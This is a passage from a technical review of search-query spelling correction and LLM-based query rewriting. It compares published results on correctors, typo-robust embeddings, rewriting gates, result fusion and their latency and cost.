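### Correctors against typo-trained encoders

Zhuang and Zuccon compared spell-checking with a typo-trained encoder. On MS MARCO queries with artificial errors, Microsoft's spell-checker recovered 88% of the performance that an ordinary BERT-based model lost to the errors. CharacterBERT with self-teaching recovered 67%, and a simple rule-based checker recovered 50%. On the real errors in DL-Typo, Microsoft's checker recovered 99% and CharacterBERT 43%. With typo-aware pretraining, ToRoDer, a later model by Zhuang and colleagues, reached 72%.

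Microsoft's checker may have had an advantage on MS MARCO, because its training data could include the correct versions of these Bing queries. That possible advantage does not explain its success on DL-Typo, whose queries come from AOL.

Plain correction by a language model failed in *QE-RAG* but worked in the fact-checking test, perhaps because the fact-checking test used GPT-4o, a far stronger model than the Llama3 used in *QE-RAG*. The tweets in the fact-checking test also averaged about 40 words, which gives a corrector much more context than a short question does. The quality of the corrector seems to matter more than the choice between correcting and training.

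Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm a corrector can do before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose one query in five is misspelled, and the embedding model loses 8% of its score on such queries, which is typical of general-purpose embedding models built on language models. A corrector that fixed every error would raise the average score by 1.6%. If it also changed 12% of the correct queries, as Amazon's small network did, the benefit would disappear if those changes lowered the score on the affected queries by an average of 17%. If it changed 47% of them, as Claude Haiku did, an average loss of about 4% would be enough.

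For Contriever, fixing every error would raise the average score by 8.4%. Haiku's changes would have to lower the score by about 23% each to cancel that gain, so an operator with an older embedding model can accept a much less careful corrector.

### Results from live searches

Several companies have tested correctors on their customers. Amazon launched Garg and colleagues' small network for Japanese music searches in November 2025 and found that people listened for longer, though the researchers don't report how much longer. They chose a cautious corrector because they think overcorrecting harms users more than missing an error. For popular queries, a list of checked corrections also overrides the network's output.

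*GUIDE* (2026) describes a corrector for Chinese searches that uses information about which characters sound or look alike. It replaced a Qwen language model trained on tens of thousands of hand-labelled corrections. In a ten-day test on 4.2% of the traffic in September 2025, annotators found misspellings in 2.58% of randomly sampled queries with the Qwen corrector and 0.86% with the new one. The number of searches rose by 0.122%.

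This is a large improvement over an already trained language model, but it affects fewer than 2% of queries. A rise in search volume is also ambiguous, because people may search more when they like the results or when they have to try again.

*PRECISE* (2026) tests two ways of rewriting shopping-search queries. One translates them and corrects errors, and the other is a more complex method meant to preserve context. The paper reports gains in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

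| Measure | Translation and correction | More complex rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | +571 | +426 |
| Clicks per query session | +304 | +93 |
| Clicks per query session, Hinglish queries | +406 | −259 |

On these Hinglish queries, which mix Hindi and English, the more complex method did worse than no rewriting. The simpler method both corrected and translated the queries, so these results don't show how much the spelling correction contributed. Clicks also don't prove that customers found what they wanted.

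None of these live tests compared a corrector with a more robust embedding model, which is the choice that many developers face.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors turn one valid word or number into another, so neither a person nor a program can detect them from the text alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied how such errors affect language models that answer questions. They swapped or replaced letters and digits in a tenth of the words and tried several repairs, using Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The table shows recovery shares for accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

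| Repair | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | 30% | −10% | 13% | −29% |
| Same model corrects the text | −600% | −620% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, corrects the text | 114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each test had only 100 examples, and on BoolQ the errors had lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points or less, so even a small change in accuracy is a large percentage of that drop. But self-correction lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, which is too large a fall to be chance. It happened because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

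When letters were swapped, the spell-checker often chose a real but wrong word. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does more harm than the original misspelling. The fragments of a misspelled word at least mark it as unusual, while nothing marks a wrong word in fluent text as an error. An embedding model has the same problem, since it may recover part of the meaning from fragments but will represent "corset" as a piece of clothing.

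They also built a repair program that looked for rare, surprising or fragmented words and replaced them with similar entries from a vocabulary. It detected damaged words fairly well, but restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time. These repairs did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the four language models on either task, whereas restoring the original tokens brought accuracy back completely.

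Numbers were the hardest case. When an error changed a number in a mathematics problem the model had previously solved, the model got it wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the errors affected only words. A misspelled word usually has few plausible originals, and the surrounding words help identify the right one. But if "15 apples" becomes "51 apples", both versions are good English, so no dictionary or language model can recover the original from the text alone.

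The study did not test search, but queries contain the same kind of error. In the United States, form 1098 reports mortgage interest and form 1099 reports various kinds of income. The 8 and 9 keys are next to each other. Suppose five times as many people search for form 1099 as for form 1098, and one in 500 of those looking for form 1099 types 1098 by mistake. Then about 1% of the people who type "form 1098" want form 1099. A corrector that changed the number would help that 1% and send everyone else to the wrong form.

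The same is true of medical opposites such as "hypokalemia" and "hyperkalemia". Retrieved passages help only if the typed version matches nothing, as with a product number that doesn't exist. Training the embedding model to tolerate errors doesn't solve the problem either, because moving "form 1098" closer to "form 1099" would make the results worse for people who typed what they meant. The search engine needs information from outside the query, such as the user's previous searches. Otherwise, it can show results for the typed version and suggest the other.

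## When rewriting makes retrieval worse

Old estimates suggest that 14% to 26% of queries contain a typing error, so roughly three quarters or more have none. Some of these are vague or use unsuitable terms, but many are already good search queries, and a system that rewrites every query changes them too. Several recent studies measured how this affects retrieval.

### Rewriting questions that were already clear

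*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) tested the simplest kind of rewriting, in which a language model is given only the query and writes a replacement. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, was told to keep the user's intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. It changed at least 98% of the queries in three BEIR datasets: 648 financial questions from FiQA, 300 scientific claims from SciFact, and 50 questions from TREC-COVID, whose documents are research papers about the coronavirus.

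Two small embedding models, MPNet and BGE, then ran the searches, each as published and after further training on FiQA questions. The table gives nDCG@10 for the original and rewritten queries.

| Embedding model | FiQA | FiQA, rewritten | SciFact | SciFact, rewritten | TREC-COVID | TREC-COVID, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.513 | 0.559 |
| BGE | 0.391 | 0.357 | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.683 |
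| MPNet, trained on FiQA | 0.507 | 0.452 | 0.658 | 0.659 | 0.509 | 0.563 |
| BGE, trained on FiQA | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.742 | 0.734 | 0.722 | 0.717 |

On average, rewriting lowered the score by 9.0% on FiQA, made almost no difference on SciFact and raised the score by 5.1% on TREC-COVID. The loss on FiQA appeared with all four models and is too large to be due to chance. A different rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also lowered MPNet's score on FiQA, by 7.7%.

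The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain. With only 50 queries, the 95% confidence interval for MPNet's gain runs from 0.001 to 0.094, and the gain is no longer significant after correcting for testing three datasets. BGE's starting score is also suspiciously low. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, measured 0.781 for the same model with the original queries, while Kotte measured 0.672 before rewriting and 0.683 after.

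Rewriting helps some queries and hurts others, which can't be seen from the averages. With MPNet, 35% of the FiQA queries did worse after rewriting, 19% did better and 46% were about the same. On TREC-COVID, 60% did better, but 32% did worse.

### How a changed word loses the right document

Kotte gives examples of queries whose results changed sharply:

| Original wording | Rewritten wording | nDCG@10 before | After |
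|---|---|---|---|
| "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA | "rollover" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "taking over payments" | the same, "in e-commerce platforms" | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| "1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC" | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| doing your "homework" on stocks | "independent research" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "2019-nCOV" | "COVID-19" | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| "rapid testing" | "rapid diagnostic tests" | 0.21 | 0.54 |

A Roth IRA is an American retirement account. The document that answers the first question always uses "transfer". The rewrite also changed the question slightly, because "rollover" usually means moving money from one retirement account to another. In the second and third examples, Ministral added a detail that the user had not given. Only the "homework" rewrite is a fair paraphrase, and it failed because the relevant document uses the user's informal phrase.

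Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" helped because most of the papers use the later name. The rewriter had learned that both names refer to the same disease, which a small embedding model may not have.

Nearly every rewrite replaced at least one word, whether the results got worse (96.0% of cases), got better (95.9%) or stayed the same (95.3%). Kotte therefore argues that what matters is whether the new words are closer to those in the documents, and defines two measures to test this. The vocabulary overlap ratio is the share of a query's different words that occur in at least one relevant document:

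overlap = (query words found in the relevant documents) / (all different words in the query)

If a query has five different words and the relevant document contains all of them, the ratio is 1. Replacing "transfer" with a word the document lacks lowers it to 0.8. On FiQA, rewriting lowered the average from 0.564 to 0.550. This fall is statistically significant but tiny, equivalent to losing one matching word in about every seven ten-word queries, so it can explain only part of a 9% loss.

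The corpus term frequency ratio compares a new word with the word it replaced:

ratio = (frequency of the new word in the collection) / (frequency of the old word)

If "COVID-19" occurs fifty times as often as "2019-nCOV", the ratio is 50. On FiQA, the median ratio was 1.68 for queries that improved and 1.01 for those that got worse, which fits Kotte's explanation. On TREC-COVID, the mean was 1,153 for improved queries and 2.7 for worsened ones, but a single replacement with a ratio of about 28,000 among the 24 improved queries would be enough to produce that mean. The medians were much closer, at 2.54 for improved queries and 1.99 for worsened ones, and queries whose results did not change had the highest median, 2.81.

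Neither measure can identify harmful rewrites in advance. A system can't calculate the overlap without knowing the relevant documents, which it is still trying to find. It can calculate the frequency ratio from word counts in the collection, but the ratio separates good rewrites from bad ones poorly. The ratio was above 1 for 83% of the TREC-COVID queries that got worse and only 71% of those that improved. Selecting rewrites with a high ratio would also favour overcorrections such as changing the surname "Furset" to "corset", which replaces a rare word with a common one.

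### Adding an answer the model does not know

Kotte's rewriter replaced the query with another short query. Other methods have the language model write what a relevant document might contain. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), the model writes a plausible answer to the question, and the system embeds that answer instead of the question. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a biomedical search system, justifies this on the grounds that even a partly wrong answer resembles the relevant documents in language and structure more than the question does. Query2doc also generates a passage, but attaches it to the original query.

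Both methods depend on the model's knowledge. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) asked language models to answer each question, then separated the questions the models could answer from those they could not. For questions with short answers, a response had to match the reference answer exactly. For the others, GPT-4 Turbo graded the responses and accepted partly correct ones.

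They compared adding keywords, adding a Query2doc passage, and rephrasing the question with GaQR, a model trained for that purpose. The table shows the effect on Contriever's nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100), with Llama-3-8B as the rewriter.

| Questions | Original score | Keywords added | Passage added | Question rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer known | 39.81 | +4.31 | +2.52 | +2.16 |
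| Natural Questions, not known | 41.72 | +1.47 | −2.34 | +0.55 |
| TriviaQA, answer known | 39.48 | +0.90 | +0.34 | +1.10 |
| TriviaQA, not known | 35.50 | +1.11 | −1.92 | +0.07 |
| MS MARCO, answer known | 38.62 | −4.38 | −8.24 | −3.39 |
| MS MARCO, not known | 44.07 | −8.63 | −14.10 | −7.13 |
| BioASQ, answer known | 32.46 | −0.65 | −1.89 | −0.40 |
| BioASQ, not known | 46.43 | −7.48 | −10.02 | −5.67 |

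On Natural Questions, a generated passage raised the score by 2.52 points when the model could answer the question and lowered it by 2.34 when it could not. On the other three datasets, passages also had a worse effect when the model could not answer. Higher starting scores may explain part of the difference on MS MARCO and BioASQ, because the questions the model could not answer scored higher there without a passage and so could fall further. On TriviaQA, those questions had lower starting scores, and the passages still had a worse effect on them.

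Rephrasing a query depends less on the model's knowledge than writing a passage to answer it, because rephrasing requires no facts. A model can turn "Where was Arve Furset born?" into "What is the birthplace of Arve Furset?" without knowing who that is. But it has to name a place if it writes a passage answering the question, and a wrong name can pull the query towards documents about that place. Abe and colleagues found support for this explanation with BM25 on MS MARCO. When the model didn't know the answer, adding keywords or passages did not improve searches for "what" and "who" questions, whose answers often contain names, but still improved searches for "how" questions. When it knew the answer, passages helped BM25 more than rephrasing did.

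On MS MARCO, all three methods harmed Contriever even when the language model could answer the query. Length may be one reason, because Contriever averages its token vectors. When a six-word query gains a 100-word passage, the user's words make up only about 6% of the average. The methods rarely harmed BM25 in these tests, and on Natural Questions a generated passage raised its score by 7 to 9 points. Results with BM25 therefore don't reliably predict how expansion affects an embedding model.

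### Ambiguous queries

Expansion can also narrow a search too much when a query has several meanings, as "MS symptoms" does. Abe and colleagues tested this with AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that several people, places or things share. For names with at least four meanings, a generated passage lowered the share of relevant documents that appeared in Contriever's first 100 results from 72.8% to 47.3%. For names with two or three meanings, the share fell from 88.7% to 71.7%.

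They then scored each meaning separately, using Wikipedia page views to measure its popularity. Expansion did little harm to searches for the most popular meanings but became less effective for rarer ones. With Contriever, rephrasing lowered the share for the most ambiguous names by 18 points, about as much as adding keywords did.

The effect is less clear by other measures. On AmbigDocs, Contriever's nDCG@10 fell further for the less ambiguous names. On AmbigQA, another dataset, expansion helped Contriever with both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Only 23% of its ambiguous questions concern a shared name, and many of the rest leave open a date or the kind of answer wanted. Abe and colleagues suggest that the relevant documents for such questions resemble one another, so one expansion can suit several meanings.

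### Stronger rewriters and harder questions

The language models in these two studies are now old. Abe and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, and Kotte used Ministral 8B and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. Bigdeli and colleagues tested ten rewriting methods with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, released in 2025. The table gives nDCG@10 for BGE.

| Test set | Original query | Query2doc | Range over all ten methods |
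|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 0.702 | 0.728 | 0.697–0.755 |
| TREC DL 2020 | 0.677 | 0.739 | 0.642–0.739 |
| SciFact | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.737–0.761 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.616–0.626 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.781 | 0.806 | 0.774–0.806 |
| FiQA | 0.406 | 0.415 | 0.392–0.429 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.407 | 0.431 | 0.325–0.440 |
| TREC-News | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.433–0.490 |

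With GPT-4.1, Query2doc improved the results on seven of the eight sets, but it caused large losses with Llama-3-8B and Contriever. This may be because GPT-4.1 can answer more questions correctly and because the embedding models differ. The choice of method still mattered, since on DBPedia a single request for related keywords lowered BGE's score by a fifth. On ArguAna, all ten methods lowered the score slightly.

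On FiQA, the ten methods changed BGE's score by between −3% and +6%, while Kotte's rewriting lowered it by 9%. The stronger rewriter may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that most of the ten methods add to the original query rather than replace it, so the word "transfer" would remain.

Weaker rewriters do not always cause large losses. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) used Gemma-2-9B with Contriever on three collections, and every expansion method, including HyDE and Query2doc, stayed within 0.03 of the score without expansion.

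Trials in which the leading models of 2026 rewrite well-formed queries are hard to find. These models would probably make fewer factual mistakes and add fewer unfounded details. They would still have to guess whether the best document uses "homework" or "research", because the query alone doesn't indicate which.

Rewriting helps most when a query and its answer have few words in common. In BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, the answer to a question about a dying houseplant might be in a document on root biology. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 search methods on BRIGHT using queries that GPT-4 had extended with step-by-step reasoning. The average nDCG@10 rose from 18.6 to 24.7 on a 100-point scale. Contriever's score doubled, from 11.1 to 22.5, while the strongest model, DIVER, gained only 2.9 points.

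Even in BRIGHT, rewriting queries with any of five language models lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics and LeetCode programming problems. These problems are already precise, and Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the added reasoning diluted them. *RAG without Forgetting* (2026) also found that expanding queries added noise on datasets where they already matched the documents well.

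### Rewrites that people consider faithful

The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark deliberately uses rewriting to make the task harder. Frank and Afli generated the rewrites with Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and English scores fell by about 4.6 points, excluding translation.

Three annotators judged these rewrites mostly faithful. They rated 100 examples of each kind from 1 to 5, and the average for each kind, excluding translation, was between 3.8 and 4.4. Expansion received the highest rating, yet it changed the ranking of the embedding models more than any other kind except translation. So a developer who finds a sample of rewrites accurate can't assume that searches will work as well as before.

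The 4.6-point drop is an average over eight types of task, only one of which is retrieval, and Gemma had no instruction to make the texts easier to find. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much a search rewriter would lower scores. One embedding model, Llama-Nemotron-8B, even gained 2.5 points on English when Gemma expanded the texts.

### Cautious prompts and gates

A developer can tell the rewriter to change less. On FiQA, Kotte tried a cautious prompt that told Ministral to keep all technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms, and an aggressive one that invited it to add context. The cautious prompt harmed 23.6% of queries, the standard prompt 35.3% and the aggressive one 42.4%. Kotte does not report average scores for the cautious and aggressive prompts, so it is unclear whether cautious rewriting was better than leaving the queries alone.

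The cautious prompt's results also cast doubt on vocabulary overlap as an explanation. It lowered average overlap by 0.025, compared with 0.014 for the standard prompt, but harmed fewer queries.

Another remedy is a gate, a program that decides for each query whether to use the rewrite. Kotte trained one on FiQA to predict whether a rewrite would harm retrieval, using the change in vocabulary overlap, the share of new words and the change in length. The test was generous, because a gate in real use could not calculate the overlap, but Kotte's gate still had a ROC-AUC of only 0.593 on FiQA, where guessing would give 0.5. The table gives nDCG@10 for MPNet under different policies.

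| Policy | FiQA | SciFact | TREC-COVID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original queries throughout | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.513 | 0.556 |
| Rewritten queries throughout | 0.448 | 0.655 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| Gate | 0.499 | 0.653 | 0.537 | 0.563 |
| Rewritten queries for TREC-COVID alone | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.559 | 0.572 |
| Perfect gate | 0.530 | 0.689 | 0.594 | 0.604 |

The gate was not significantly better than never rewriting on any dataset. On FiQA, it avoided harm mainly by rejecting most rewrites. It rejected 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of the rewrites it rejected were harmful, which implies that it rejected about 78% of all rewrites.

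A perfect gate, which always picks the version with the better result, would raise the FiQA score only from 0.500 to 0.530. Even this overstates the possible gain, because picking the better result after the fact raises the score even when two versions of a query are equally good on average and differ only by chance. Deciding once for each collection whether to rewrite its queries did better than the gate. Kotte identified TREC-COVID as the collection that needed rewriting after seeing the results, but an operator could make the same decision from a labelled sample of queries.

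Adding more rewrites raises the score a perfect choice would reach, but programs still choose poorly. *Route Me If You Can* (Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors that chose between the original query and ten rewrites by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. On six BEIR datasets, BGE scored 0.569 with the original queries, and a perfect choice would have given 0.671. Seven kinds of selector scored between 0.563 and 0.577, and even using the best single method for each dataset gave only 0.585. On web searches from TREC DL, all seven scored below the original query, though one scored just 0.017, which suggests a fault in that test.

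The selectors worked much better with BM25. Having a language model judge the search results from every version of a query raised the score on the web searches from 0.424 to 0.588. But this method requires running all eleven searches and then judging the results, and it gained almost nothing with BGE on BEIR.

The similarity score of the top result would be a weak signal for a gate that rewrites only low-scoring queries. Abdallah and colleagues tested how well this score predicts whether a relevant document is among the first ten results. The ROC-AUC was between 0.53 and 0.60 for all 14 search methods, where 0.5 is chance.

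Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, they used GPT-4o to generate 30 versions of each of 56 questions. They report that programs that predict search quality can reliably pick versions that lead to better final answers than the original question. Simple predictors that examine only the query often did as well as ones that must run the search first. However, the version with the best search results often did not produce the best answer, so this success may not carry over to a search engine that shows its results directly.

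*Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) describes a router that sends only some queries to a language model for rewriting. For the rest, a small network approximates how rewriting would change the query's vector. The paper reports results as good as or better than those from rewriting every query, with much less computation. But where rewriting makes retrieval worse, the router could match those results and still do worse than searching with the original queries.

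### Searching with both versions

A system can also search with both the original and the rewritten query and combine the results. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes an industrial system that merges the two lists of results by reciprocal rank fusion, the formula used in hybrid retrieval.

Fusion only partly protects a good result. Suppose the right document ranks first for the original query and 15th for the rewrite. Its combined score is 1/61 + 1/75, or 0.0297, which is still higher than the score of a document ranked eighth in both lists (0.0294). But if the right document is missing from the rewrite's results, it scores only 1/61, or 0.0164. A document ranked 50th in both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and moves ahead of it.

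Averaging the two query vectors has a similar weakness. It keeps the right document ahead of the highest-scoring wrong one only if the right document's lead with the original query is larger than its deficit with the rewrite. If it leads by 0.05 with the original query and trails by 0.08 with the rewrite, it trails by 0.015 on average.

Tu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval*, propose a more selective way to combine vectors, called DIFF. It removes from each generated passage's vector the part that points the same way as the query. What remains has a direction u, which shows where the passage would move the query, and a length ℓ. DIFF then chooses the change δ to the query that minimises

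(λ/2) ‖δ‖² + ½ Σ τ (u · δ − ℓ)²

The first term keeps the query near its original position, and the constant λ sets how strongly. The second term adds up, over all the passages, the difference between the query's actual change in each passage's direction and the suggested change in that direction. Each passage's weight τ is the system's confidence in that passage.

Ordinary averaging treats each passage as a complete target, so a passage about side effects also reduces the query's move towards dosage. Suppose five passages give changes at right angles to one another, and λ and every τ equal 1. Averaging applies one sixth of each change to the query, and DIFF applies half.

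DIFF lowers its confidence when the passages disagree. This should help when a language model can't answer correctly and generates a different answer each time. It would not help if the model made the same mistake in every passage, for example by always using the most popular meaning of an ambiguous name. Tu and colleagues report that DIFF had the best overall results with several embedding models, both with generated passages and with those from a first search.

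A system can also use the original and expanded queries for different steps. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which searches astrophysics papers, used HyDE on questions that require several papers, and the share of relevant papers among its candidates rose from 92.0% to 94.3%. For questions about a single paper, HyDE found no more of the right papers and ranked them lower. The developers plan to collect candidates with the expanded query and rank them with the original, but have not yet tested this.

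None of these studies compares searching with the original query, the rewrite, and both together on well-formed queries like those Kotte's rewriter made worse. Searching with both is a sensible precaution, but we don't know how much of the 9% loss on FiQA it would prevent.

### Time and cost

Rewriting usually takes far longer than the search itself. Abdallah and colleagues measured 12 milliseconds for a search with SBERT and 28 with DIVER. MuGI, an expansion method that writes several hypothetical passages, took an average of 16.8 seconds per query in *STORM* (2026), compared with 0.01 seconds for a BM25 search. MuGI performed best of the ten methods with BGE on FiQA, DBPedia and TREC-News.

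Smaller models and shorter outputs reduce the delay. *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (2026) measured about 0.41 seconds per query for Query2doc-style prompts on a local model with four billion parameters. That is acceptable in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, but would be noticeable in a search box that responds as the user types.

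A rewritten query also takes longer to embed. GPT-4's versions of the BRIGHT queries were several times as long as most of the originals and added 171 milliseconds to each search with E5-Mistral. The smallest embedding models showed no measurable delay. These figures appear to exclude the time GPT-4 took to rewrite the queries.

Few published figures give the cost of rewriting alone. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports $0.0023 per query, or $2,300 per million, for a system that calls a language model once to analyse the query and again to re-rank the results. Rewriting alone should cost less because it doesn't need the re-ranking prompt, which covers about a hundred candidate documents. Searching with both the original and rewritten queries adds a second search but no further call to the language model.

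Training the embedding model moves the extra computation from the live search to training. *LaSER* (2026) trains a model to do some of the reasoning within its vectors. On 80 BRIGHT queries, the model took 0.3% as long as rewriting each query and then searching, with comparable results.

Ordinary fine-tuning is simpler still. Kotte trained MPNet and BGE for one pass over about 5,000 FiQA questions, which raised their FiQA scores by 1.4% and 4.3%. Without this training, rewriting lowered their scores by 10.3% and 8.7%. On TREC-COVID, the same training raised BGE's score by 7.5% but lowered MPNet's by 0.9%. Fine-tuning requires example questions matched with relevant documents, which a new search service may not have, although Kotte suggests that it could use records of users' clicks instead.
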